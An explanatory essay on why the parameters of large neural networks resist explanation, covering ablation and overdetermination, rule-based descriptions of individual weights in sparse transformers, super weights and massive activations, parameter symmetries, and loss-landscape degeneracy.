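# Why the parameters of large neural networks resist explanation, and why narrowing a network can improve its output

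## Background: what a network's parameters are and which questions remain open

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image or a numerical code for some text, into another, such as a probability for each possible next word. The function it computes depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An automatic procedure called training starts from random values and changes them gradually until the outputs are good. The largest networks have trillions of parameters. When a developer publishes them, anyone can look up any value, but nobody can say what most of the values do.

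Much of the design around the parameters is also poorly understood. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe current training methods as largely the product of trial and error, with theory playing little part in daily practice. One such design choice is the architectural bottleneck, a layer that passes information through fewer numbers than the layers around it. Bottlenecks sometimes improve a network's output, and researchers disagree about why.

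### Neurons, matrices and rank

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products (often with one more parameter, a constant called the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and their weights form a matrix with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. Without the nonlinear function, two consecutive layers would be equivalent to one, because multiplying by one matrix and then by another is the same as multiplying once by their product.

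A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. They change with each input, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

Here is a layer of two neurons with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and no bias:

| | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron B | 3 | 6 |

The role of each weight is clear at the level of a single neuron, because a weight sets how strongly one input counts in one output. For example, if neuron A computes the sum x₁ + 2x₂ and neuron B computes 3x₁ + 6x₂, the input (1, 1) gives sums of 3 and 9. Raising A's weight on x₂ from 2 to 3 increases A's sum by the value of x₂ and leaves B's unchanged.

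B's weights are three times A's, so the layer outputs s and 3s, where s = x₁ + 2x₂. The inputs (1, 1) and (3, 0) both give s = 3, and no later layer can recover the difference between them from this output. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can pass on. This matrix has rank 1 because both outputs depend on the inputs only through s. If A's weight on x₂ were 3 instead of 2, the rows would no longer be multiples of each other, the two inputs would give (4, 9) and (3, 9), and the rank would be 2.

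A rank-1 matrix of any size can therefore be described by two lists of numbers, one for how it weights the inputs (here 1, 2) and one for how it scales the outputs (here 1, 3). Multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the other, an operation called the outer product, gives the whole matrix. A thousand-by-thousand matrix has a million weights, but if its rank is 1, two lists of a thousand numbers describe it completely.

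Researchers often test whether a part of a network matters by ablation, which means removing the part or setting it to zero, running the network again and comparing the outputs. Setting A's weight on x₂ to zero changes the output for the input (1, 1) from (3, 9) to (1, 9), but it doesn't change the output for (3, 0), because x₂ is already zero. Removing a whole matrix can also make no difference. The input (2, −1) gives s = 0, so both outputs are zero even though none of the weights or inputs are. The input (−3, 1) gives sums of −1 and −3, and ReLU turns both into zero. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) starts from the idea that a network appears not to use all its parameters on every input, so it may be possible to split the weights into parts so that any given input needs only a few of them.

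### Transformers and their size

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then go through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of neurons like A and B and processes each token separately. After the last block, one more matrix turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

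Each layer in a transformer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, which at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information through it. The stream may have hundreds of dimensions (entries in the vector) in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the channel is crowded. This crowding may lead to superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions.

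The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of its language model Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it about 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take nearly 89,000 years to read at one per second. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for the previous model, lists the same total, with a residual stream of 7,168 dimensions and 93 layers. Nearly all of these are mixture-of-experts layers, which hold many alternative MLPs ("experts") and send each token through a few of them, in this case 16 out of 896. About 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total, are active for any one token. Based on the dimensions on the card, a single matrix inside one expert has about 11 million weights.

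### How training sets the values

Training needs a measure of error, the training loss. For a language model the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. Gradient descent then works out, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, with θ for all the parameters, t for the step, L for the loss and η for the step size:

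θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

∇L, the gradient, is the list of those sensitivities, one for each parameter.

We can work through this by hand for the small layer. Suppose that the only training example has the input (1, 1) and the target outputs 4 and 9, and that the loss is the sum of the squared errors. The layer outputs 3 and 9, so the loss is 1. The gradient is −2 for each of A's weights and 0 for each of B's. With η = 0.1, A's weights move from 1 and 2 to 1.2 and 2.2, A's output rises to 3.4, and the loss falls to 0.36. Further steps bring A's weights towards 1.5 and 2.5, where the loss is zero.

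Weights of 2 and 2 would have fit the training example equally well, and so would 1 and 3. Gradient descent approaches 1.5 and 2.5 because it started from 1 and 2 and because both inputs were 1, which gave both weights the same correction at every step. The final weights therefore depend on where training began and which errors it corrected. The three pairs give different outputs for (2, 0), an input that was not in the training data. A outputs 3 with the weights that training reached, 4 with 2 and 2, and 2 with 1 and 3. The training example does not determine which of these outputs is right.

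### Four questions

Someone who asks how a neural network works may be asking what it computes, how it computes it, why training produced its particular parameters, or why those parameters work on new inputs. Answering one of these questions can leave the others open, and some are much closer to being answered than others.

A network computes the full relation between its inputs and outputs. Running it on any single input easily gives the exact output, but there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Kimi K3, for example, has a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁵² different ten-token texts. Developers can test only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and Elhage and colleagues note that creators and users of large models routinely discover capabilities, some of them harmful, years after training. People therefore know a large model's behaviour from the samples somebody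 thought to try.

A network's outputs alone do not reveal the steps that produced them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite image classifiers that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. They also cite a small transformer that did modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using a Fourier transform, a method based on waves, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies such mechanisms, has its best results on small networks. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers, and reported much less success with MLPs. Five years later, Braun and colleagues wrote that there had still been little progress on how parameters perform their computations, as opposed to what the activations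 represent. They applied their own method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is about 42,000 times smaller than Kimi K3.

Researchers also distinguish explaining one decision from explaining how a network solves a whole class of problems. It is much easier to show that the fingers in one photograph pushed a classifier towards the label "fish" than to describe how the classifier recognises fish in general.

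A complete record of training would hardly explain why it found these parameters. The update rule is explicit, and with enough storage one could keep every step, but the result would be a log of trillions of small corrections. Simon and colleagues see the beginnings of a better explanation in settings simple enough to solve with pen and paper, such as networks without nonlinear functions, and in empirical laws that relate a network's loss to its size and the amount of training data. They still call present understanding "primitive". They expect a theory that mostly describes aggregate quantities, much as the theory of gases describes pressure without following each molecule, and they say that it should not try to describe everything. Such a theory could achieve its aims and still leave the purpose of any particular weight unknown.

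The question of generalisation is why the parameters work on new inputs. Simon and colleagues point out that large networks generalise better than classical learning theory can guarantee or explain. There are partial answers but no agreed account for models of the size in use today. Knowing the mechanism would help. For example, someone who knew that the classifier relied on fingers could predict that it would do worse on photographs of fish in the sea.

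### Why open parameters are not yet an explanation

Simon and colleagues see complexity as the central obstacle to answering these questions, because a very large number of quantities interact in nonlinear ways. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write, and researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, a level of access that few sciences have.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach practical goals such as controlling it. Someone who has the weights can already predict the output for any input by running the network, but this uses no knowledge of the mechanisms and saves no computation. Researchers still lack a description much shorter than the list of weights that gives correct predictions.

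A computer chip can be explained in terms of modules made of many transistors. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes a processor roughly as follows: the chip takes an instruction from memory, decodes it, adds the contents of one register (a small store for a number) to those of another and saves the result. An engineer could trace any transistor on the chip, but this explanation hardly mentions individual transistors.

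Engineers design a chip's modules before the chip is built. Elhage and colleagues compare their own work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, and a person wrote that source code too. Sharkey and colleagues observe that developers of neural networks design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The parts of a network that engineers did design are its neurons, attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) and layers, so these were the natural first candidates for modules. But researchers found that single neurons and single attention heads respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and that some representations seem to spread over more than one layer.

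## What counts as explaining a single parameter

Neurons and attention heads often have several unrelated functions, so a natural next step is to look at single weights. A weight's role inside its own neuron is clear, but an explanation should connect the weight to the behaviour of the whole network, and that requires knowing how the rest of the network uses the neuron's sum. People who ask for such an explanation may want any of four things.

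The easiest thing to measure about a weight is its importance, which is how much the output changes when someone ablates the weight. This might be a rise of 0.0004 in the average loss over a collection of text.

A short description of when the weight matters, such as "on the Python keywords import and from", is more informative. It should correctly predict on which inputs ablating the weight will change the output, including text that nobody looked at while writing the description.

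An account of a weight's role describes what the weight contributes to a mechanism. For example, a weight might carry the signal "inside a quotation" to a neuron that later layers use to decide whether to close the quotation marks. Two weights can matter on the same inputs but have opposite roles, one raising the probability of a closing quotation mark and the other lowering it.

The last is control, the ability to change the weight to another value and know the effect beforehand. The strictest form would require deducing the network's new performance from the weights alone.

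### Why ablating every weight is not enough

It is tempting to think that anyone with the weights can get all of this by brute force. The argument goes:

1. Anyone who has the weights can read the value of each one.
2. Anyone who has the weights can set each one to zero, rerun the network and measure exactly how the outputs change.
3. What a weight does in the network is the difference that its removal makes.
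4. Therefore, anyone who has the weights can find out what each one does.

Explaining a weight by removing it assumes that its function is the same as the effect of its removal, which is doubtful. The weights' values are readable, and ablating each one in turn is possible in principle, although for a model the size of Kimi K3 this would mean repeating the whole test about 2.8 trillion times.

Suppose a tiny network should output 1 for photographs of fish and 0 for everything else. Its input x₁ is 1 if fins are visible, x₂ is 1 if scales are visible, and both weights are 1. The output is the sum s = x₁ + x₂, capped at 1. (A ReLU can cap it, because 1 − ReLU(1 − s) equals s when s is at most 1 and equals 1 otherwise.) Every fish in the test photographs shows both fins and scales.

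| Weights left in place | Sum for a fish | Output for a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1 |
| Only the one for fins | 1 | 1 |
| Only the one for scales | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Ablating either weight alone changes nothing, so according to the argument neither does anything. Yet ablating both stops the network from recognising any fish. The result also depends on the photographs. Adding one that shows only the fins makes the weight for fins important, even though the network has not changed, because ablating that weight now changes the output from 1 to 0.

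Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. Either would have been enough, so preventing only one of them would not have saved the house. Such redundancy is very common in neural networks, so a part may have a role even if ablating it changes nothing. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability methods systematically miss such causes.

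The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Each weight of the fish detector is sufficient but not necessary, and ablating one weight at a time tests only for necessity. A single weight would be hard to test for sufficiency in a real network, because no signal would reach it if all the other weights were zero. Researchers can test larger parts by running the network on an input that lacks some piece of information, copying in the part's activations from a run whose input included it, and checking whether the behaviour appears.

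Ablating weights in pairs would expose the fish detector. But even the small language model that Braun and colleagues studied has 67 million parameters, which makes about 2 × 10¹⁵ pairs. Testing them all would still miss any function that three weights share.

Another problem is that when a weight helps on some inputs and hurts on others, its average effect depends on the test text. For example, a weight might raise the probability of "York" after "New". Ablating it increases the loss by 0.2 wherever the text continues with "York" and reduces it by 0.2 wherever the text continues with "Zealand". If the test text mentions both places equally often, the average effect is zero. The weight looks harmful in a guide to the Pacific and useful in an American newspaper, although its role is the same in all three cases. Some weights may also do harm that serves no purpose and exists only because several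 features share the same dimensions.

Ablation can also miss the steps that lead to an intermediate result. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. His survival depends on ducking, and he ducked because of the boulder, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller found something similar in Pythia-70m, a small language model. Earlier researchers had looked for the parts that affect how the model continues a numbered list. They found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item, but nothing that explained what activates this feature. When Mueller looked for the parts that affect the feature itself, he found a chain of earlier steps, from features that detect particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

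Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an ablation supports a claim about its average effect on some measure of behaviour over the tested prompts. It does not show that the ablated part is the only mechanism for the behaviour, or that the result will hold for other prompts.

Brute force can therefore produce an accurate record of how each weight affects the network's output on each tested input, but that record would be far longer than the list of weights.

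### Describing when a weight matters

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used a language model to shorten this record. They studied four small transformers. Two were sparse, meaning that training had forced most of their weights to be exactly zero. One of these was trained on Python code and had about 99% zeros, and the other was trained on simple stories and had about 98%. The other two were ordinary dense models, Pythia-70m and a counterpart of the story model with the same architecture. The researchers drew a random sample of nonzero weights from the MLP layers of each model.

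The researchers set each weight to zero in turn, ran the network over a body of text and compared its next-token probabilities at every position with those of the intact network. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. It is never negative, so an improvement at one position cannot cancel harm at another. They kept the positions that made up 90% of the total divergence and showed them to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, with eight tokens of context on either side. The model wrote a short Python function that returns true or false for any position in a text, plus a one-line summary. For one weight in the code model, the function checked whether the token was "import" or "from". The researchers collected 100 such functions per weight and kept the one with the best score.

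To score a rule, they let the weight work only at the positions where the rule is true and set it to zero everywhere else. Let L₀ be the average loss of the intact network, L(off) the loss with the weight zeroed everywhere, and L(rule) the loss with the weight working only where the rule is true. Then

recovery = 1 − (L(rule) − L₀) / (L(off) − L₀)

Suppose that zeroing the weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10, far more than zeroing a typical weight would. If restoring it only where the rule is true brings the loss back to 2.02, the recovery is 0.8. The inverse is the same measure with the weight restored only where the rule is false, so a loss of 2.08 in that case gives an inverse of 0.2. A weight counts as interpretable if the recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25 and the rule is true at no more than half of all positions.

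The limit of one half matters because a rule that is always true would otherwise get a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. In most of the examples that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim print, recovery and inverse add up to about 1, so the inverse adds little information and it is mostly the limit that excludes vague rules. In effect, a weight is "interpretable" if a short rule that picks out at most half of the text accounts for at least three quarters of the weight's effect on the loss. A rule that picked half of the positions at random would score about 0.5 and fail.

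A rule might also fit only the text it came from, so the researchers cut each body of text into twelve slices and wrote the rules using only one. They scored each rule again on a second slice, and then on the remaining ten. In the strictest test, a weight passes only if its average score over those ten slices is reliably high. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

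| Model | Same text | One new slice | Ten new slices, strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code model, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Story model, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Story model, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The dense models have some successes in the first column, but the best of 100 rules will sometimes fit a text by luck, and almost all of these successes disappear on new text. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns. The strictest test supports about 10 to 15%.

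The weights that passed were mostly the important ones. Among weights in the sparse models whose ablation changed the average loss by at least 0.0001, roughly a quarter passed the strictest test. The dense models had very few weights with effects that large, and the sample from Pythia-70m had none. This may partly explain the gap between the sparse and dense models, since a barely measurable effect is hard to describe, but the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size.

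The percentages also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Across four such models, the share of interpretable weights varied by up to 30 percentage points and was higher with stronger models. The four transformers ranked in the same order each time, so the comparison between sparse and dense models is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they count the zeros, which they call trivially interpretable because they contribute nothing. About 99% of the code model's weights are zeros, and 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test.

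The descriptions are informative when they work. One neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector for verbs of speech, because it is most active on words such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six of these matter on verbs of speech. Three suppress the neuron on verbs of thought such as "believed", and one suppresses it on "would" and "could". Seven matter at commas and full stops, and the remaining three have narrower jobs. The neuron's activation is the sum of all these contributions, so nobody could have separated them by looking at the activation alone.

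One of those narrower weights matters on the word "as", with a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. A weight that helps in one place and hurts in others would produce such numbers. If removing it everywhere raises the loss by 100 units, the weight must lower the loss by 122 units around "as" and raise it by 22 elsewhere, so a network that used it only around "as" would do better than the original. The researchers warn that a recovery above 1 can also be numerical noise when the total effect is tiny.

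Another weight, in the code model, stops the network from closing a quotation too early. When rules could refer only to the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When rules could look back up to eight tokens, the best one for the same weight scored 0.83. Other weights that the method failed to explain could also need more expressive rules, because a Python function that looks at a few neighbouring tokens cannot easily express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". For this reason, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their figures as a lower bound on what the method could find.

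They also say that their rules cover when a weight matters, not what it computes. Someone who knows that a weight matters on "import" and "from" does not know whether it raises the probability of a module name or lowers the probability of something else. The scoring only switches the weight on and off, so a good rule also doesn't predict the effect of doubling the weight. And the new slices came from the same kind of text as the first one, so the rules may not hold for other kinds of text.

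### Super weights: important but not meaningful

If more important weights were also more meaningful, the most important ones should be the easiest to explain. The best test is the "super weight" described in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Removing this single weight from Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, makes the model produce gibberish. The weight is in the MLP of an early layer, in the matrix that writes the results back to the residual stream.

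| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss rose from 1.74 to 7.10. The 7,000 other weights were the largest in the model apart from the super weight, and some were larger than it, but removing them all at once did little damage. When Yu and colleagues gave the intact model the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", it assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its most likely continuation was "the", at 9.0%.

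Removing the super weight ruins unrelated predictions as well, so nobody would conclude that it stores the fact that winter is cold. The weight is enormously important, but it is hard to describe when it matters. Yu and colleagues found that it creates a huge activation in one dimension of the residual stream, which then persists through the rest of the network at the same size and position, whatever the prompt. An obvious description would therefore be "at the position of the huge activation". To see how much this explains, they removed the weight and put the activation back by hand. That restored about 42% of the lost accuracy, but perplexity only fell from 1,211 to 721. In terms of loss, the recovery is about 0.1, far below the 0.75 that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim require. A rule that covered all positions would recover everything but fail for being too broad. So the weight whose removal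 does the most damage to the model could well fail a test that a weight for the word "import" passes.

The size of the damage from removing a part is also a poor measure of what that part contributes. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that switching off three neurons in the language model Gemma-7B raised its perplexity from 9.98 to about 6 × 10²¹. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, which is at most a few hundred thousand. The damaged model is much worse than that because it gives the right tokens almost no probability. Losing the knowledge held in three neurons can't explain so large an effect. More likely, the rest of the network malfunctions when it receives activations unlike any in its training.

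Later work has made super weights more credible but narrowed what they can be used for. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights caused the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 texts they tried, so the effect does not depend on a particular input. They found no effect in five other models and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But in those models they had picked the largest weights, whereas Yu and colleagues look for spikes in activations and point out that the super weight is not the largest. The result shows that a weight's size is a bad guide to its importance, but leaves open whether those five models have super weights elsewhere.

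Subramanian and colleagues also found that important weights can be worse ones to adjust than randomly chosen weights. OLMo-1B scored 61% on a set of four-choice science questions. When they trained only its largest weights (between 100 and 8,192 of them), accuracy fell to about 25%, the level of random guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix, accuracy rose to 64%.

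The effects of small edits are no easier to predict. Yu and colleagues found that making the super weight somewhat larger improved accuracy very slightly on average, with gains on some tests and losses on others. Huge activations of this kind are closely connected with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), removing the sinks entirely makes a model worse, but weakening them moderately makes it better, an improvement that no one could have predicted from the ablation result alone.

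To explain the super weight, researchers had to explain its role, and most of that explanation concerns the architecture. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced the huge activations in several models. They appear mainly on the first token of a text, almost regardless of what it is. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65% of the vocabulary triggers them in first position. This happens because the first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention layers apply the same fixed operation to it in every text and push its vector towards one direction. An early MLP strongly amplifies vectors that point in that direction, partly through a few unusually large weights. One of these is very probably the super weight, because *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes a neuron, 7890, that writes to dimension 2533, and Yu and colleagues list the same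 coordinates for Llama 2 7B.

Before each later layer, the network rescales the vector to a standard length. The huge entries dominate the result, so those layers receive nearly the same vector for the first token in every text. Attention heads can attend to this token by default when nothing else is relevant. Layers near the end of the network cancel the huge entries. Sun and colleagues conclude that these activations work as "implicit parameters", constants that the network computes instead of storing. This fits an earlier finding, summarised in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), that the huge activations do not form in networks that have explicit parameters for the same purpose.

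A network can also perform well without a huge activation like the one that seemed indispensable in Llama-7B. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing only how the models rescale vectors. The standard design had a perplexity of 10.1 and activations of up to 3,818. With an additional rescaling step after each layer, perplexity was 9.8 and the largest activation was 520. Another variant had a perplexity of 10.0 and a largest activation of 92. The experiment did not target single weights, so it doesn't show whether these models still have one they cannot do without.

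## Different parameter values, same behaviour

Sun and colleagues' models reached nearly the same perplexity with very different activations. Two networks can also give the same output for every possible input and still have different parameters. Anyone explaining a weight therefore has to ask whether its value reflects what the network does or is only one of many that would produce the same behaviour.

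### Changing the weights without changing the function

Consider a small network with one input x and two ReLU neurons:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x) + ReLU(−x)

One neuron has an input weight of 3 and an output weight of 2. The other has −1 and 1. The network outputs 6 for x = 1 and 1 for x = −1.

Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, changes only the order in which their outputs are added. A layer of n neurons has n! (1 × 2 × … × n) possible orderings, and they all compute the same function. Ten neurons have about 3.6 million orderings. For the 11,008 neurons in one MLP layer of Llama-7B, the number of orderings has almost 40,000 digits.

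Rescaling a neuron also changes nothing. ReLU(cz) equals c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so one can divide a neuron's input weights and bias by c and multiply its output weights by c. With c = 3 the example becomes

f(x) = 6·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

An input weight of 0.001 and an output weight of 6,000 would work equally well, because only their product matters. Rescaling cannot change the sign of the input weight, because the scaling factor c must be positive and no positive factor turns ReLU(−x) into ReLU(x).

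There is more freedom where two matrices follow each other with no nonlinear function in between. The product UV equals (UR)(R⁻¹V) for any invertible matrix R, that is, any matrix whose effect another matrix, R⁻¹, can undo. Here are two ways to compute x₁ + x₂ in two steps:

| | Intermediate numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | x₁ and x₂ | 1·(x₁) + 1·(x₂) |
| Rewritten | x₁ − x₂ and x₂ | 1·(x₁ − x₂) + 2·(x₂) |

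Ablating the last output weight leaves x₁ in the original and x₁ − x₂ in the rewritten version. So even an exact ablation result can depend on how the network is written. Reordering and rescaling neurons don't cause this problem. For example, zeroing the 3 in 2·ReLU(3x) removes the same contribution as zeroing the 1 in 6·ReLU(x).

Such products occur in low-rank layers, which replace one large matrix with two narrow ones, and in every attention head. A head multiplies each token's vector by one matrix to get a "query" and by another to get a "key". The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much the first token attends to the second. Two further matrices determine what information the head moves. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), a head's behaviour depends only on the product of each pair, so the individual matrices are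 largely arbitrary.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows how this misleads engineers who rank the parts of a network by their gradients, a substitute for ablation that takes less computation. In the small network, a slight increase in the input weight of 3 raises the output at x = 1 by twice the increase. In the rescaled version, the same increase in that neuron's input weight raises the output by six times the increase, so the gradient is three times as large. Kim multiplied the query matrices of attention heads by constants and divided the key matrices by the same constants, which left all predictions unchanged. In 66 tests on text classifiers, typically only one of the three top-ranked heads was still in the top three after this rescaling. In the largest of 14 pruning tests, the two rankings for a sentiment classifier differed on four of the 22 heads to remove. One pruned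 model had an accuracy of 94.84% and the other 50.92%, about what guessing would give.

### Why neurons are special and residual dimensions are not

The matrix R cannot be inserted between a layer's input and output weights if there is a ReLU between them. Rotating the activations (1, −1) by 90 degrees gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), and rotating this gives (0, 1). The results differ because ReLU acts on each number separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes.

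Researchers therefore say that the neurons of an MLP form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture singles out. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the parameter changes that leave the behaviour of common components the same. Two linear layers allow any invertible change of axes between them. With an elementwise function in between, usually only reordering and some form of scaling are possible, and for tanh the only possible scaling is flipping signs.

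No elementwise function acts directly on the residual stream. *ARO* (2026) describes how to rotate the whole stream of a modern transformer without changing any output, by applying the rotation to every matrix that writes to the stream and undoing it in every matrix that reads from it. The normalisation before each layer does not interfere, because it depends on the vector's length, which rotation preserves.

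This limits what one can learn from a single weight in an MLP. Each entry of the layer's input matrix connects one dimension of the stream to one neuron. The neuron is a real unit of the computation, but the dimension is one of many possible axes. If a neuron's weights on two dimensions are 3 and 4, a rotation of the stream can turn them into 5 and 0. Taken together, the neuron's input weights still describe a direction in the stream, and no rotation changes how well this direction lines up with what an earlier neuron writes.

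Trained networks are less symmetric than their architecture allows. The huge activation caused by the super weight sits in a single dimension of the residual stream, although a rotation could spread it over thousands. Training is a plausible cause. Developers usually train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. Plain gradient descent with momentum, by contrast, respects the rotational symmetries of attention heads, according to *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026). Training for sparsity also favours particular axes, because rotating a network that is 99% zeros would fill in most of the zeros. This may be one reason why Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could describe more weights in sparse transformers than in dense ones.

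### Is it only relabelling?

One can object that symmetries are mere relabelling, like renaming the variables in a program, which makes it no harder to understand. On this view, a convention would remove the symmetries. For instance, researchers could rescale every neuron so that its input weights have length 1, sort the neurons by output weight, and record only the products of attention matrices. Both versions of the small network would then become 6·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, rescaled tiny recurrent networks before trying to explain them.

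Kim's results support the objection. When Kim balanced each pair of matrices before computing gradients, the rankings led to identical decisions in every test. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) proposes rewriting a transformer's computation entirely in quantities that do not depend on the choice of axes.

But a standard form removes few parameters. Llama-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and each head works in 128 dimensions. An invertible matrix of that size has 16,384 free numbers, and each head allows two such matrices, which makes about 34 million for the whole model. Rotating the residual stream, which has 4,096 dimensions, adds about 8 million, rescaling neurons adds 0.35 million, and sorting them adds none. The total is about 42 million, or 0.6% of the parameters. This is an upper bound, because the model's method of encoding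 word positions restricts some of these transformations.

A convention can also miss that two networks are equivalent. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a ReLU neuron with an input weight of 0 and a bias of either 0 or −1. The neuron always outputs zero with either bias, but no rescaling turns one version into the other. Mathematicians have proved that the known symmetries are the only ones for certain tanh networks, but for ReLU networks they have proved this only under additional conditions.

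The choice of version also affects training. For positive x, the first neuron's contribution is the product of its two weights times x, and a small gradient step changes that product in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. This sum is 13 for weights of 2 and 3 but 37 for weights of 6 and 1, so for the same error, the neuron's contribution changes almost three times as fast in the rescaled network.

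### Directions in which the loss hardly changes

The larger freedom in choosing parameters is approximate, and no relabelling can remove it. Neuron A from the background section could fit its one training example with several pairs of weights, which give different functions that agree on the data. Whenever two inputs are always equal in the training data, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. If the inputs are nearly always equal, this change barely affects the loss. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) argues that this abundance of equivalent choices, called degeneracy, makes the parameters "an obfuscated view" of the features a network computes.

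Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, measure degeneracy using the volume V of nearby parameter settings that increase the loss by at most ε. For small ε, V shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and the extra loss is (a − 2)² + (b − 3)². The settings with extra loss of at most ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the extra loss is only (a − 2)², then b can take any value, the acceptable settings form a strip of width 2√ε, and λ = ½. Making the tolerance ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's width only tenfold. A network with d parameters would have λ = d/2 if the data determined every parameter in the way a and b are determined in the first example. When λ is smaller, the parameters can be stored with fewer digits.

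The researchers tested this on the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded all weights to a grid and looked for the smallest number of grid values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). The theory predicts a linear relationship for the logarithm of the number, not the number itself, so the result supports the general link more than the exact formula. The tolerance was also generous, since an extra loss of 0.5 multiplies perplexity by 1.65. The estimates of λ are also sensitive to how they are computed.

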